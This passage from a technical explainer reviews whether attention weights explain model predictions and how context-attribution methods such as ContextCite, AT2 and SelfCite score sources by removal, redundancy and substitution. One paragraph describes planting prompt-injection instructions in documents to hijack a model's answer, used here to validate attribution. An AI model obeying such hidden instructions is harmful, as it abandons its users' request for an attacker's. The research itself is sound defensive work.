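For the first test, they deleted each word in turn and recorded the change in output. They also computed the gradient for each word with the attention weights held fixed. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.37 means two rankings put about two thirds of word pairs in the same order. The table gives averages, with a range where the two classes differ. The "separate words" encoder processes each word independently of the others.

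| Texts | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes (diabetes or not) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The agreement is much better when the encoder doesn't mix the words. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from treating the weight on a hidden state that mixes several words as a score for one word.

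Jain and Wallace acknowledge that long texts contain many unimportant words, whose ranking by importance may be mostly noise. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher than attention's agreement with these measures by more than 0.2 on average. They allow that attention may agree with the other measures about the few most important words.

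For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights and kept the text and hidden states the same. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in output. Many outputs hardly changed, even when the original attention had concentrated on one word. The main exception was hospital notes from patients with diabetes, where shuffling often changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes are strong evidence of the disease.

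They then searched for the most different set of weights that kept the output almost the same:

maximise JSD(α′, α) subject to |ŷ′ − ŷ| ≤ 0.01

Here α and ŷ are the original weights and predicted probability, and α′ and ŷ′ are the new ones. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69, its maximum, when they cover entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set.

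In the example of "a superb film", any weights that add up to 1 give a score of 2 when the three hidden states are identical. This is weak evidence about whether "superb" matters, because none of the alternative weights remove the word from the hidden states. It does show that a heat map of the weights can't identify the word responsible for the score.

### Zeroing the weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, gave attention an easier test by asking only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, whatever words those states represent. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and ran the final classification layer again. Without rescaling, the weighted average of the hidden states would shrink towards zero "in a way never encountered during training". This is the same out-of-distribution objection raised against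 masked inputs, applied to hidden states.

For a linear final layer, the effect of this operation on a class score has a simple formula. Let vᵢ be the score that hidden state i would give by itself, and s the score for the whole text. Zeroing αᵢ and rescaling lowers the score by

αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ) × (vᵢ − s)

The weight is only one of the two factors in this product. If a hidden state carries much the same information as the rest of the text, vᵢ is close to s and removing the item changes the score little, however large its weight. The effect can also be negative. With αᵢ = 0.5, vᵢ = −1 and s = 1, removing the item raises the score by 2. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether an item is evidence for or against a class.

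Serrano and Smith used four datasets. In one, models sorted questions into ten topics, and in the other three they sorted film, product and business reviews by rating. Some models applied attention only to words, and others applied it first to words and then to sentences. Some had a recurrent encoder, some had a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its near neighbours, and some had no encoder.

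Serrano and Smith first removed one weight at a time from the recurrent models with sentence attention. In 8% to 12% of the texts, removing the largest weight changed the decision and removing a random one did not. The reverse happened in no more than about 3%, so the largest weight is usually more important than a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the decision, even though these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to weigh. They suggest that several sentences often each contain enough evidence for the decision, a redundancy that can't be detected by removing one weight at a time.

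They therefore removed weights cumulatively, from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. The attention ranking usually needed fewer removals than the random one, but for 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

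The gradient had an advantage in this test because the test changes attention weights, and the gradient estimates the effect of such a change, including its direction. The comparison shows that attention doesn't give the best ranking for this test, but it doesn't show that the gradient would be better at finding the words whose deletion matters.

The encoder again made a large difference. In some recurrent models with word attention, the decision typically changed only after nearly all the weights were removed. It changed sooner with convolutional encoders, and much sooner still with no encoder. In the models with no encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words across many positions.

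Rescaling does not fully answer the out-of-distribution objection. The result is still an average of real hidden states, but after 90% of the weights are gone, it may consist entirely of states the model almost always ignored. Once no weights are left, the test inserts a vector of zeros, which is as arbitrary as a grey square. Late changes in the decision may therefore depend partly on how the classifier responds to unfamiliar averages. The results exclude texts whose decision had not changed even after all the weights were removed.

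### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept Jain and Wallace's evidence that attention correlates poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. But they dispute the argument that attention weights don't explain a prediction if very different weights can produce nearly the same one.

One objection is that the model computes attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, and Jain and Wallace removed that component and inserted weights of their own. They had conceded that the component might be unlikely to produce such weights. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) later noted that changing the weights without retraining can bias an evaluation.

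Altered attention weights, like masked inputs, can be criticized as unfamiliar to the model, but this criticism is stronger against the search for alternative weights than against shuffling. The concern with deletion tests is that unfamiliar inputs change the output too much. Shuffled weights are unfamiliar too, yet the output often stayed the same, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for that result. The search, however, can look through many unnatural sets of weights for one that happens to preserve the output.

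Their other reason is that a second explanation does not make the first one wrong. A two-class model reduces its input to one number, and the average review in the film dataset has 179 tokens, so many different weightings will produce the same number. Randomly shuffling the weights had more effect on the questions about news articles, which have many possible answers.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own on the two-class tasks. They first trained models with all the attention weights fixed at the same value, to see whether attention was needed. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy on the positive class) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They dropped the news and newsgroup datasets from the later tests, because attention can't be tested as an explanation on tasks where a model does about as well without it.

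Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different random seeds to see how much attention weights normally vary. The weights varied surprisingly little on short film reviews but a lot on notes from patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those notes is less impressive.

The third test used the weights in a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this model too. The table shows this model's F1 scores, including those with weights from the adversary described below.

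| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia type | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Copied from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copied from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with the weights it learned for itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something about the importance of words that is not specific to one model. But the BiLSTM's weights may have helped for another reason. The BiLSTM processed the whole text before assigning them, so they could reveal its prediction, much as the position of a single pixel revealed the digit in the experiment by Jethani and colleagues. If a model put its weight on gloomy words whenever it had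 classified a review as negative, its weights would help the simple model even if those words had not led to the classification.

The last test replaced Jain and Wallace's search with a trained adversary, a complete model that has to compute its own attention for every text. Its training minimises

(difference from the original model's predictions) − λ × (difference from its attention weights)

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. Such models do exist. On long film reviews, one matched the original's F1 score and differed from its predicted probabilities by 0.014 on average, while its attention differed by a JSD of 0.405. But the differences were smaller than the separate searches for each text had suggested. For one review, Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on a single word, while the trained adversary had to leave sizeable weights on several.

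The adversary's weights also guided the simple model poorly on three of the four datasets. On the diabetes notes, this is partly because the adversary was a worse classifier than the original, with an F1 score of 0.690 at the λ used. On the film reviews, the adversary was nearly as accurate as the original, so its weights must have been high on words that reveal little by themselves.

Training an adversary avoids unnatural weights but has the same problem as retraining, because the adversary is a different model. The adversary shows that a BiLSTM can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, but it doesn't show that the original model's attention misdescribes that model. Wiegreffe and Pinter think their results should still make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction, though they see less of a problem if the aim is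 only a plausible account.

Later work did not settle the dispute. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a study in which attention agreed with other importance measures on tasks with two texts, such as a question and a passage, but was not faithful on tasks with only one text. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for input words should prefer attention to methods designed to produce them. One answer is that attention takes less computation than erasure, which runs the model again for each removal. This difference matters more with large language models.

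### Learning which attention heads to trust

A transformer has many attention layers, and each layer has several heads that compute separate sets of weights. A model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer has 1,152 weights for every pair of words, so there is no single heat map to read. Researchers usually simplify this by averaging over all the heads. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used this average as a comparison method for finding which sentences a model had relied on. The average came close to the paper's own removal-based scores on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

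Averaging assumes that every head is equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give an example in which Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the length of a player's field goals. One head attends strongly to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attend to apparently unrelated parts of the passage. Their method, AT2, therefore learns a coefficient for each head:

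score of source i = Σ θ_ℓh × A_ℓh(i)

The sum runs over every layer ℓ and head h. Source i can be a word or a sentence. A_ℓh(i) is the head's attention to that source while the model generates the answer, and θ_ℓh is the head's learned coefficient.

The coefficients come from removal experiments. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers hid randomly chosen tokens 32 times, on average half of them each time, by blocking attention to them in all layers and heads. They recorded the probability of the original answer each time, then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the logit of that probability. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it is done only once, and attributing a new answer afterwards requires no removals.

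They tested the scores on summaries and answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on a reasoning model from DeepSeek, where the sources included the model's own written reasoning. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. AT2 beat both the plain average and the gradient throughout. It did about as well as fitting a new linear model to many removals for each example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the average did badly. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences. Computing the scores took less than half as long as running the model once.

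These results reframe the 2019 dispute by showing that attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of removal, at least in these models. But the reader has to know which heads to use, and this comes from the removal experiments. Because the coefficients can be negative, the scores can be too, unlike attention weights. The results do not support treating one head, or the average of all heads, as an explanation.

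AT2's success also depends on whether the removal test is valid. The method learns to predict how a model responds when about half of its text is hidden. If part of that response comes from how unusual the masked input is, the coefficients will reflect that too. Testing the scores by hiding more text in the same way cannot reveal the problem. Deleting the words instead of blocking attention to them would be a useful check, since the remaining words would then close up and change position.

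Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two further limits. The scores are additive across sources, so they miss interactions between them. Attention also contributes to the probabilities of all possible next words, not only the one the model outputs. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, so words that support "dog" may get high scores even when the model writes "cat".

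Researchers have since extended the idea to images. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses each head's attention to an image region to predict how blocking that region would change a passage of the model's reasoning. The method learns only from examples the model answered correctly, so its scores may be less reliable for the mistakes that a developer would most want to explain.

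## Removing sources from a language model's context

Language models often answer questions from text supplied with the question, such as search results or a long report. This text is the context, and its parts, which can be words, sentences or whole documents, are called sources. Context attribution scores each source by its effect on a statement the model generated. Most methods compute these scores by removing sources and running the model again, though learned attention weightings can also produce them. The tester can delete a source without putting anything in its place.

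### Causing a statement and supporting it

Suppose a report mentions that a company's sales rose to $5 million, and the model writes that they rose by $5 million. No sentence in the report supports this claim, but one sentence caused it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who introduced the attribution method ContextCite in 2024, call attribution corroborative if it identifies sources that support a claim, and contributive if it identifies sources that caused the model to write it. A corroborative method would find no source for the sales claim, but a contributive method should find the sentence that the model misread, which is more useful to someone trying to correct the mistake.

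Conversely, a sentence may fully support a claim that the model would have made without it. Citation checks usually assess only whether the cited text supports the claim, whereas deletion tests measure whether the text affected the model's output.

### Measuring the effect of removal

Let C be the context, Q the question and R the model's response. The probability p(R | C, Q) is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token of R, given C, Q and the earlier tokens of R. To attribute one statement in a longer response, the tester multiplies only the probabilities of that statement's tokens, still conditioning on the earlier part of the response.

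Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k highest-scoring sources together:

top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k sources, Q)

A larger drop is better. This is one point on a deletion curve, with a language model's response in place of a class label.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores. The tester draws m random subsets of the sources, S₁ to S_m, and runs the model on each subset. If τⱼ is the score of source j, then

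LDS = rank correlation between p(R | Sᵢ, Q) and Σⱼ∈Sᵢ τⱼ, over i = 1, …, m

The LDS is close to sensitivity-n, except that its subsets vary in size, so adding a constant to every score can change it. With scores of 2, 0 and 0, keeping only the first source gives a sum of 2 and keeping the other two gives 0. Adding 3 to every score makes the sums 5 and 6, which reverses the predicted order.

### How ContextCite works

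ContextCite fits a simple model of how the response depends on the sources:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep each source with probability ½ and delete the rest.
3. Run the language model on what is left and record the probability p of the original statement.
4. Convert p to the logit scale, y = log(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, but logits can take any value, which suits a linear fit.
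5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 32 times or more.
6. Fit a sparse linear model to the results and use its weights as the scores.

The last step uses LASSO, a form of regression that chooses an intercept b and weights w to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼvᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if run i kept source j and 0 if it did not. The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero.

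In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression could not determine 98 weights from 32 runs, but LASSO could find a good fit because only two sentences mattered much. The logits fell into four clusters, one for each combination of those two sentences being present or absent. The effect of removing both was nearly the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model described the response well.

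Such sparsity seems to be common. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more, and they usually found only a few relevant sentences, even in long contexts. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of relevant sources and d is the total. The Wikipedia articles in one of their datasets averaged 166 sentences, so removing each sentence in turn would take far more than 32 runs.

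The method is essentially LIME applied to sentences, without LIME's extra weight on samples close to the original. It matched or beat leave-one-out, averaged attention, gradients and text similarity on both measures.

### A method made from its own test

These results are not fully independent tests of the methods. ContextCite has an advantage on the LDS because it learns to predict the effect of random removals, and the LDS measures how well it predicts them. Leave-one-out has a similar advantage on the top-1 drop, which it maximises by definition.

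Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) raise this objection in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, and their results for the model Qwen3-8B fit it well. AttriBoT is a faster approximation of leave-one-out.

| Dataset | Top-1 drop, ContextCite | Top-1 drop, AttriBoT | LDS, ContextCite | LDS, AttriBoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA (questions about one article) | 61.66 | 99.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
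| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 45.20 | 92.24 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 51.86 | 104.86 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Each method does best on the measure built from its own kind of removal, though not in every case. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite did best on both measures for all three datasets.

A better check is to plant the cause, so that the correct attribution is known without a removal test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with prompt injection, hiding instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. For Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of handcrafted attacks and 85% of computer-optimised ones, though each of these tests used only about 20 examples. An instruction that takes over the whole response is also an easy cause to find.

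In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation instead of the planted text. However, the model refused even without the planted text.

### Fewer runs, and a guarantee

ContextCite chooses all its subsets at random. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each subset based on earlier results. Their method maintains a range of plausible weights for every sentence. Before each run, it draws one set of weights from these ranges and keeps in the context only the sentences whose drawn weights are positive. The result of the run then narrows the ranges. The method therefore tests sentences that look important more often, but it still sometimes tests uncertain ones.

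Pan and colleagues' method needed up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods for similar quality. On HotpotQA, they removed the sentence each method ranked highest and measured how similar the new answer was to the old one, where lower is better. Their method scored 0.509 after 40 runs, compared with 0.527 for SHAP and 0.598 for ContextCite after 60. On news summaries, it did about as well as SHAP.

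They also compared the scores with sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. The top-ranked sentence was one of these for 78% of 200 questions, compared with 68% for SHAP and 5.5% for random scores. This check avoids the circularity, but it measures whether a sentence supports the answer rather than whether the model used it. If the model answered from a different sentence or from memory, a correct contributive attribution would look wrong.

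Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove how many runs it takes to estimate every leave-one-out effect. They let each source fade gradually, with a weight of 0 for fully present and 1 for fully hidden, by reducing the attention it receives. The gradient at zero gives a first estimate of each source's effect. Random combinations of higher derivatives then correct for curvature. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition called stability, an error of about ε requires a number of runs proportional to

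√log(1/ε) / ε

This does not grow with the number of sources. They also prove that no method limited to the same kind of query can do better by more than a constant factor. Each run takes more compute than an ordinary one because it also computes derivatives.

The experiment used only one question, 12 passages and Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers directly measured the effect of removing the passage that contained the answer, and estimated the effects of removing the other 11. The higher-order terms shrank over the four orders they examined, as stability requires, but one prompt isn't enough to show that this is typical. They acknowledge that with 12 passages, removing each one in turn may be quicker than estimating. The guarantee covers only leave-one-out effects, so if removing a passage changes nothing, the method will accurately report a score near zero, whatever the reason.

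### Rewarding citations that pass a removal test

Removal can also train a model to cite. In SelfCite, a method from Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, the model writes a statement r followed by the numbers of the sentences that it cites, E. Two quantities measure the citation:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is large if the cited sentences were necessary, and the hold is high if they are sufficient by themselves. Their sum is the reward, and the middle term cancels:

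reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Chuang and colleagues sampled ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. They also trained the model to prefer high-reward citations. Together, the two steps raised the average citation score over five datasets from 73.8 to 79.1. The score was based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so a contributive reward improved a corroborative measure. The two kinds of attribution must therefore overlap a good deal in these tasks.

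The reward tends to favour longer citations. To stop the model from learning simply to cite more, the shorter citation in each training pair was padded with random nearby sentences.

The reward also favours redundant citations when the context repeats a fact. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and a statement has a probability of 0.8 if the context contains at least one of them and 0.01 if it contains neither. Using natural logarithms, the reward for citing both is log(0.8/0.01) ≈ 4.4. The reward for citing only one is log(0.8/0.8) = 0, because the other remains in the context. A reader would need only one of the two sentences to check the claim.

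### Whether a shortened document is ordinary text

The out-of-distribution objection seems weaker for deleted text than for masked photographs. Language models train on documents of many lengths, and a report with one paragraph missing is usually still a normal report. Deletion also leaves no grey square or mask token for the model to respond to.

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John, so the text now falsely says that John sometimes visits San Francisco. The shortened text still reads naturally, so a detector of unusual text would not flag it. Randomly removing half the sentences, as ContextCite does, will break many such references in a closely argued document.

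Keeping the response fixed creates a further difficulty. An image classifier gives every label a probability for any picture, but the tester of a language model measures how likely the model is to write the original response from the shortened context. Without the evidence, the model might instead write that the document does not give the answer. In one news summary, the sentence ContextCite ranked highest had a score of 34.3 on the logit scale, which means that removing it divides the odds of the original statement by about 8 × 10¹⁴. A tenth of that score would already divide the odds by about 30. Differences between very large drops mostly reflect how improbable a statement is when the model would no longer write it anyway.

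Keeping the response fixed can also hide a source's effect. Suppose the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When the tester attributes the second sentence, the first is still there, and the model can work out the age from it. Removing the source of the birth date then has little effect, although the age ultimately came from that source.

The objection is stronger when the sources are single words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a test designed to disturb the input less than deleting all the top-scoring words at once. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, replaces the embeddings of the other words with zeros, and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change.

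They found that the test rewarded methods for keeping more words. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while four gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21. The random scores got 0.132 on the test's sufficiency measure, and the gradient-based methods got 0.086 to 0.089.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the words, π:

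(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep an average of 1.1 words out of three. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6. The order stays the same and only the amount of text changes.

With the amount controlled, every method beat random scores on average sufficiency for Llama. But on the companion measure, which removes the high-scoring words, attention and two methods that alter the input still did slightly worse than random. Methods generally beat random scores only when π was above one half. Huang and Chan suggest that the task may need more context or that the top words may be in the wrong order. The model may also respond erratically once most embeddings are zero, much as ResNet-50 did with blacked-out patches. Huang and Chan concede that the altered embeddings may still differ from natural text.

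The top-k drop fixes the number of sources removed but not their length, so the test removes more text for a method that ranks long sentences highly. This is a mild form of the flaw that Huang and Chan corrected.

### When another source states the same fact

Documents repeat facts, so removing one copy leaves the others. This is the same redundancy as in the max example, but in documents it is easy to find and count. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked questions about long reports, papers and slides. For 19.5% of the questions in one benchmark, a second place in the document stated a required fact just as well as the place marked as correct. One report gave the same survey result, 92%, in two charts and two passages of text.

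They then covered the relevant lines with grey boxes, or replaced them with a placeholder for the text-only model, and asked the questions again. The table shows how many originally correct answers stayed correct.

| Model | Repeated fact, marked place hidden | Repeated fact, every known copy hidden | Unrepeated fact hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
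| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

For 41% to 56% of the answers about repeated facts, hiding only the marked place did not change the answer, but hiding every copy did. Hiding random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers. The samples are small (25 to 32 answers about repeated facts per model), but the effect is large in all four models. Some answers did not change even under full masking because the value was still visible in a figure or a logo.

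Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that a removal test can seem to answer at once. Removing one passage shows whether that passage is necessary, and removing all copies of a fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact. No combination of removals shows which copy the model read, because a model that read only the first copy and a model that read only the second can behave identically whichever copies are missing.

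ContextCite handles repetition better than leave-one-out because its random subsets sometimes omit every copy. Suppose m sentences state the same fact, and the logit is D higher whenever at least one is present. With enough runs and no LASSO penalty, a sentence's weight is the average logit with it minus the average without it. These differ only when all the other copies are missing, which has probability 1/2^(m−1), so

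weight of each copy = D / 2^(m−1)

With two copies, each has a weight of D/2, the same as its Shapley value. With five copies, each has a weight of D/16, while its Shapley value is D/5. The five weights add up to less than a third of D, so the fact as a whole looks less important the more often the document repeats it. There is also a 36% chance that none of 32 random subsets omits all five copies, in which case the fact appears to have no effect.

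Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite split the score for a repeated fact among its copies. The marked passage got about a third of the usual score, and all the copies together got about as much as a single unrepeated passage. The best rank ContextCite gave to a marked passage averaged 2.7 for facts without copies and 13.0 for repeated facts.

The proposed remedy is to find the copies of the fact and mask them together. A model describes the fact in the passage, searches the document for possible copies, and checks whether each one states the same fact. Masking the copies it found produced 78% of the extra effect of masking all the hand-marked copies. The search still missed many copies. Because the copies are masked together, a tester can learn whether the fact mattered but not which passage supplied it.

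Trinh and colleagues show how far necessity and sufficiency can differ. They gave Qwen3-32B six passages with each cybersecurity question. Supplying only the passage that ContextCite ranked first recovered 57% of the accuracy gain from the full context, while removing that passage from the full context lost only 7% of the gain.

### When the model already knows the fact

A tester can find and delete copies of a fact in the document, but removing text from the context does not remove a fact stored in the model's weights. If a model learned in training that a treaty dates from 1990, deleting the only passage with the date may leave its answer unchanged.

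Trinh and colleagues distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it carries. To control the models' knowledge, they fine-tuned three models on one collection of cybersecurity texts and held back another. Each question came with three passages from each collection, so each model had been fine-tuned on half the passages it was given.

Trinh and colleagues compared each attribution method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most, agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56. Scores from the three methods based on the response's probability also tended to fall after fine-tuning. They regard the changed rankings as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer contributes whether or not the model also knows its content.

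That does not follow if attribution is meant to be contributive. The fine-tuned model is a different model, and if its output no longer depends on a passage, the passage's score should fall. Fine-tuning may also change rankings for reasons unrelated to what the model learned, so a model fine-tuned on other subjects would be a useful comparison.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could reveal which passages came from the training collection. The best of four methods labelled 52% of the passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods were not designed for this task, and the researchers had to add rules for turning scores into labels. A low score could mean that the model already knew the passage's content, but it could also mean that the passage was irrelevant or that another passage repeated it.

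Trinh and colleagues warn that this ambiguity also affects SelfCite's reward. If the model gives a statement a probability of 0.8 from memory, whatever the context contains, the reward is log(0.8/0.8) = 0 for every possible citation. A sentence that proves the statement then gets the same reward as one about something else.

### Changing the fact instead of removing it

Contradicting a source might show whether a model took a claim from that source or from memory, even if removing the source can't. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) find a value, usually a date, that appears in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it throughout the passages with a false one and ask the question again. They count the original claim as coming from the passages if the model gives the false value, and from memory if it repeats the true one. They discard unclear cases.

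By this standard, 1.2% of the claims came from memory for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In all but the two smallest models, at least 89% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

The first version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could have "2029" in its text. A model that read the right year in the title appeared to have remembered it. Correcting this error roughly halved the measured rates. An incomplete substitution therefore misleads in the same way as removing a source but leaving a copy in the context.

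Abbas and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores could separate the two kinds of claim. They report the AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, six models | 0.541–0.667 |
| ContextCite, Qwen2.5-7B only | 0.507 |
| Change at the disputed value when the context is removed, six models | 0.697–0.877 |

The ContextCite result is based on only 35 claims from memory, and its 95% interval is 0.413 to 0.605. Even so, neither removal method comes close to identifying where a claim came from. Repetition among the passages explains only part of this failure, because removing the whole context and scoring the full sentence still gave only 0.619 to 0.751.

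The method in the last row of the table does better. It measures how much more certain the model is with the context than without it, counting only the tokens that carry the disputed value. But this mainly detects whether the model could already state the value without the context. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for 220 of the claims, and it still followed the altered passages for 191 of them. Among those 220 claims, the AUROC fell to 0.651.

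### A failed test or a different question

Two simple models show why removal performs so badly. Both have memorized that a treaty dates from 1990. The first answers from the passage if there is one and from memory otherwise, while the second always answers from memory.

| Model | Passage says 1990 | Passage removed | Passage says 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the passage | 1990 | 1990 | 1991 |
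| Uses its memory | 1990 | 1990 | 1990 |

Removing the passage has no effect on either model's answer, and more precise measurement would not help. Only the altered passage separates them.

Leave-one-out correctly measures whether the model would have given this answer without the passage, and both models would have. Someone who wants to shorten a context without changing the answers needs that information. But a low score does not prove that the model ignored the passage, since the first model used it. Abbas and colleagues similarly distinguish how much a passage contributes to a claim's probability from whether the claim originated from it. The low AUROC is therefore evidence against using removal scores to identify origins, but not against their accuracy as measures of removal's effect.

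Substitution also has a weakness, because it creates a conflict that the original context did not contain. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims attributed to memory was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The original claims had not changed, so many of the labels must depend on how believable the false date was. Qwen2.5-14B's output included an objection to the conflicting source in about a quarter of cases. An absurd date might well cause a model that has read the passage to answer from memory instead, and the test would then count the original claim as remembered.

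The altered passages therefore pose a new form of the out-of-distribution problem. Their wording is ordinary, but they contradict what the model learned, and the model may behave differently than it would if the two agreed. Small, believable changes reduce the problem. The method also needs a suitable value to change, and only 16.5% of the answers in a dataset of long explanations contained one.

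A tester can check whether removal will be uninformative by asking the question with no context, which takes little compute. If the model gives the same answer, low scores for the passages show only that it could answer without them. If it can no longer answer, memory probably doesn't explain low scores, and the tester should look for copies of the fact elsewhere in the context.
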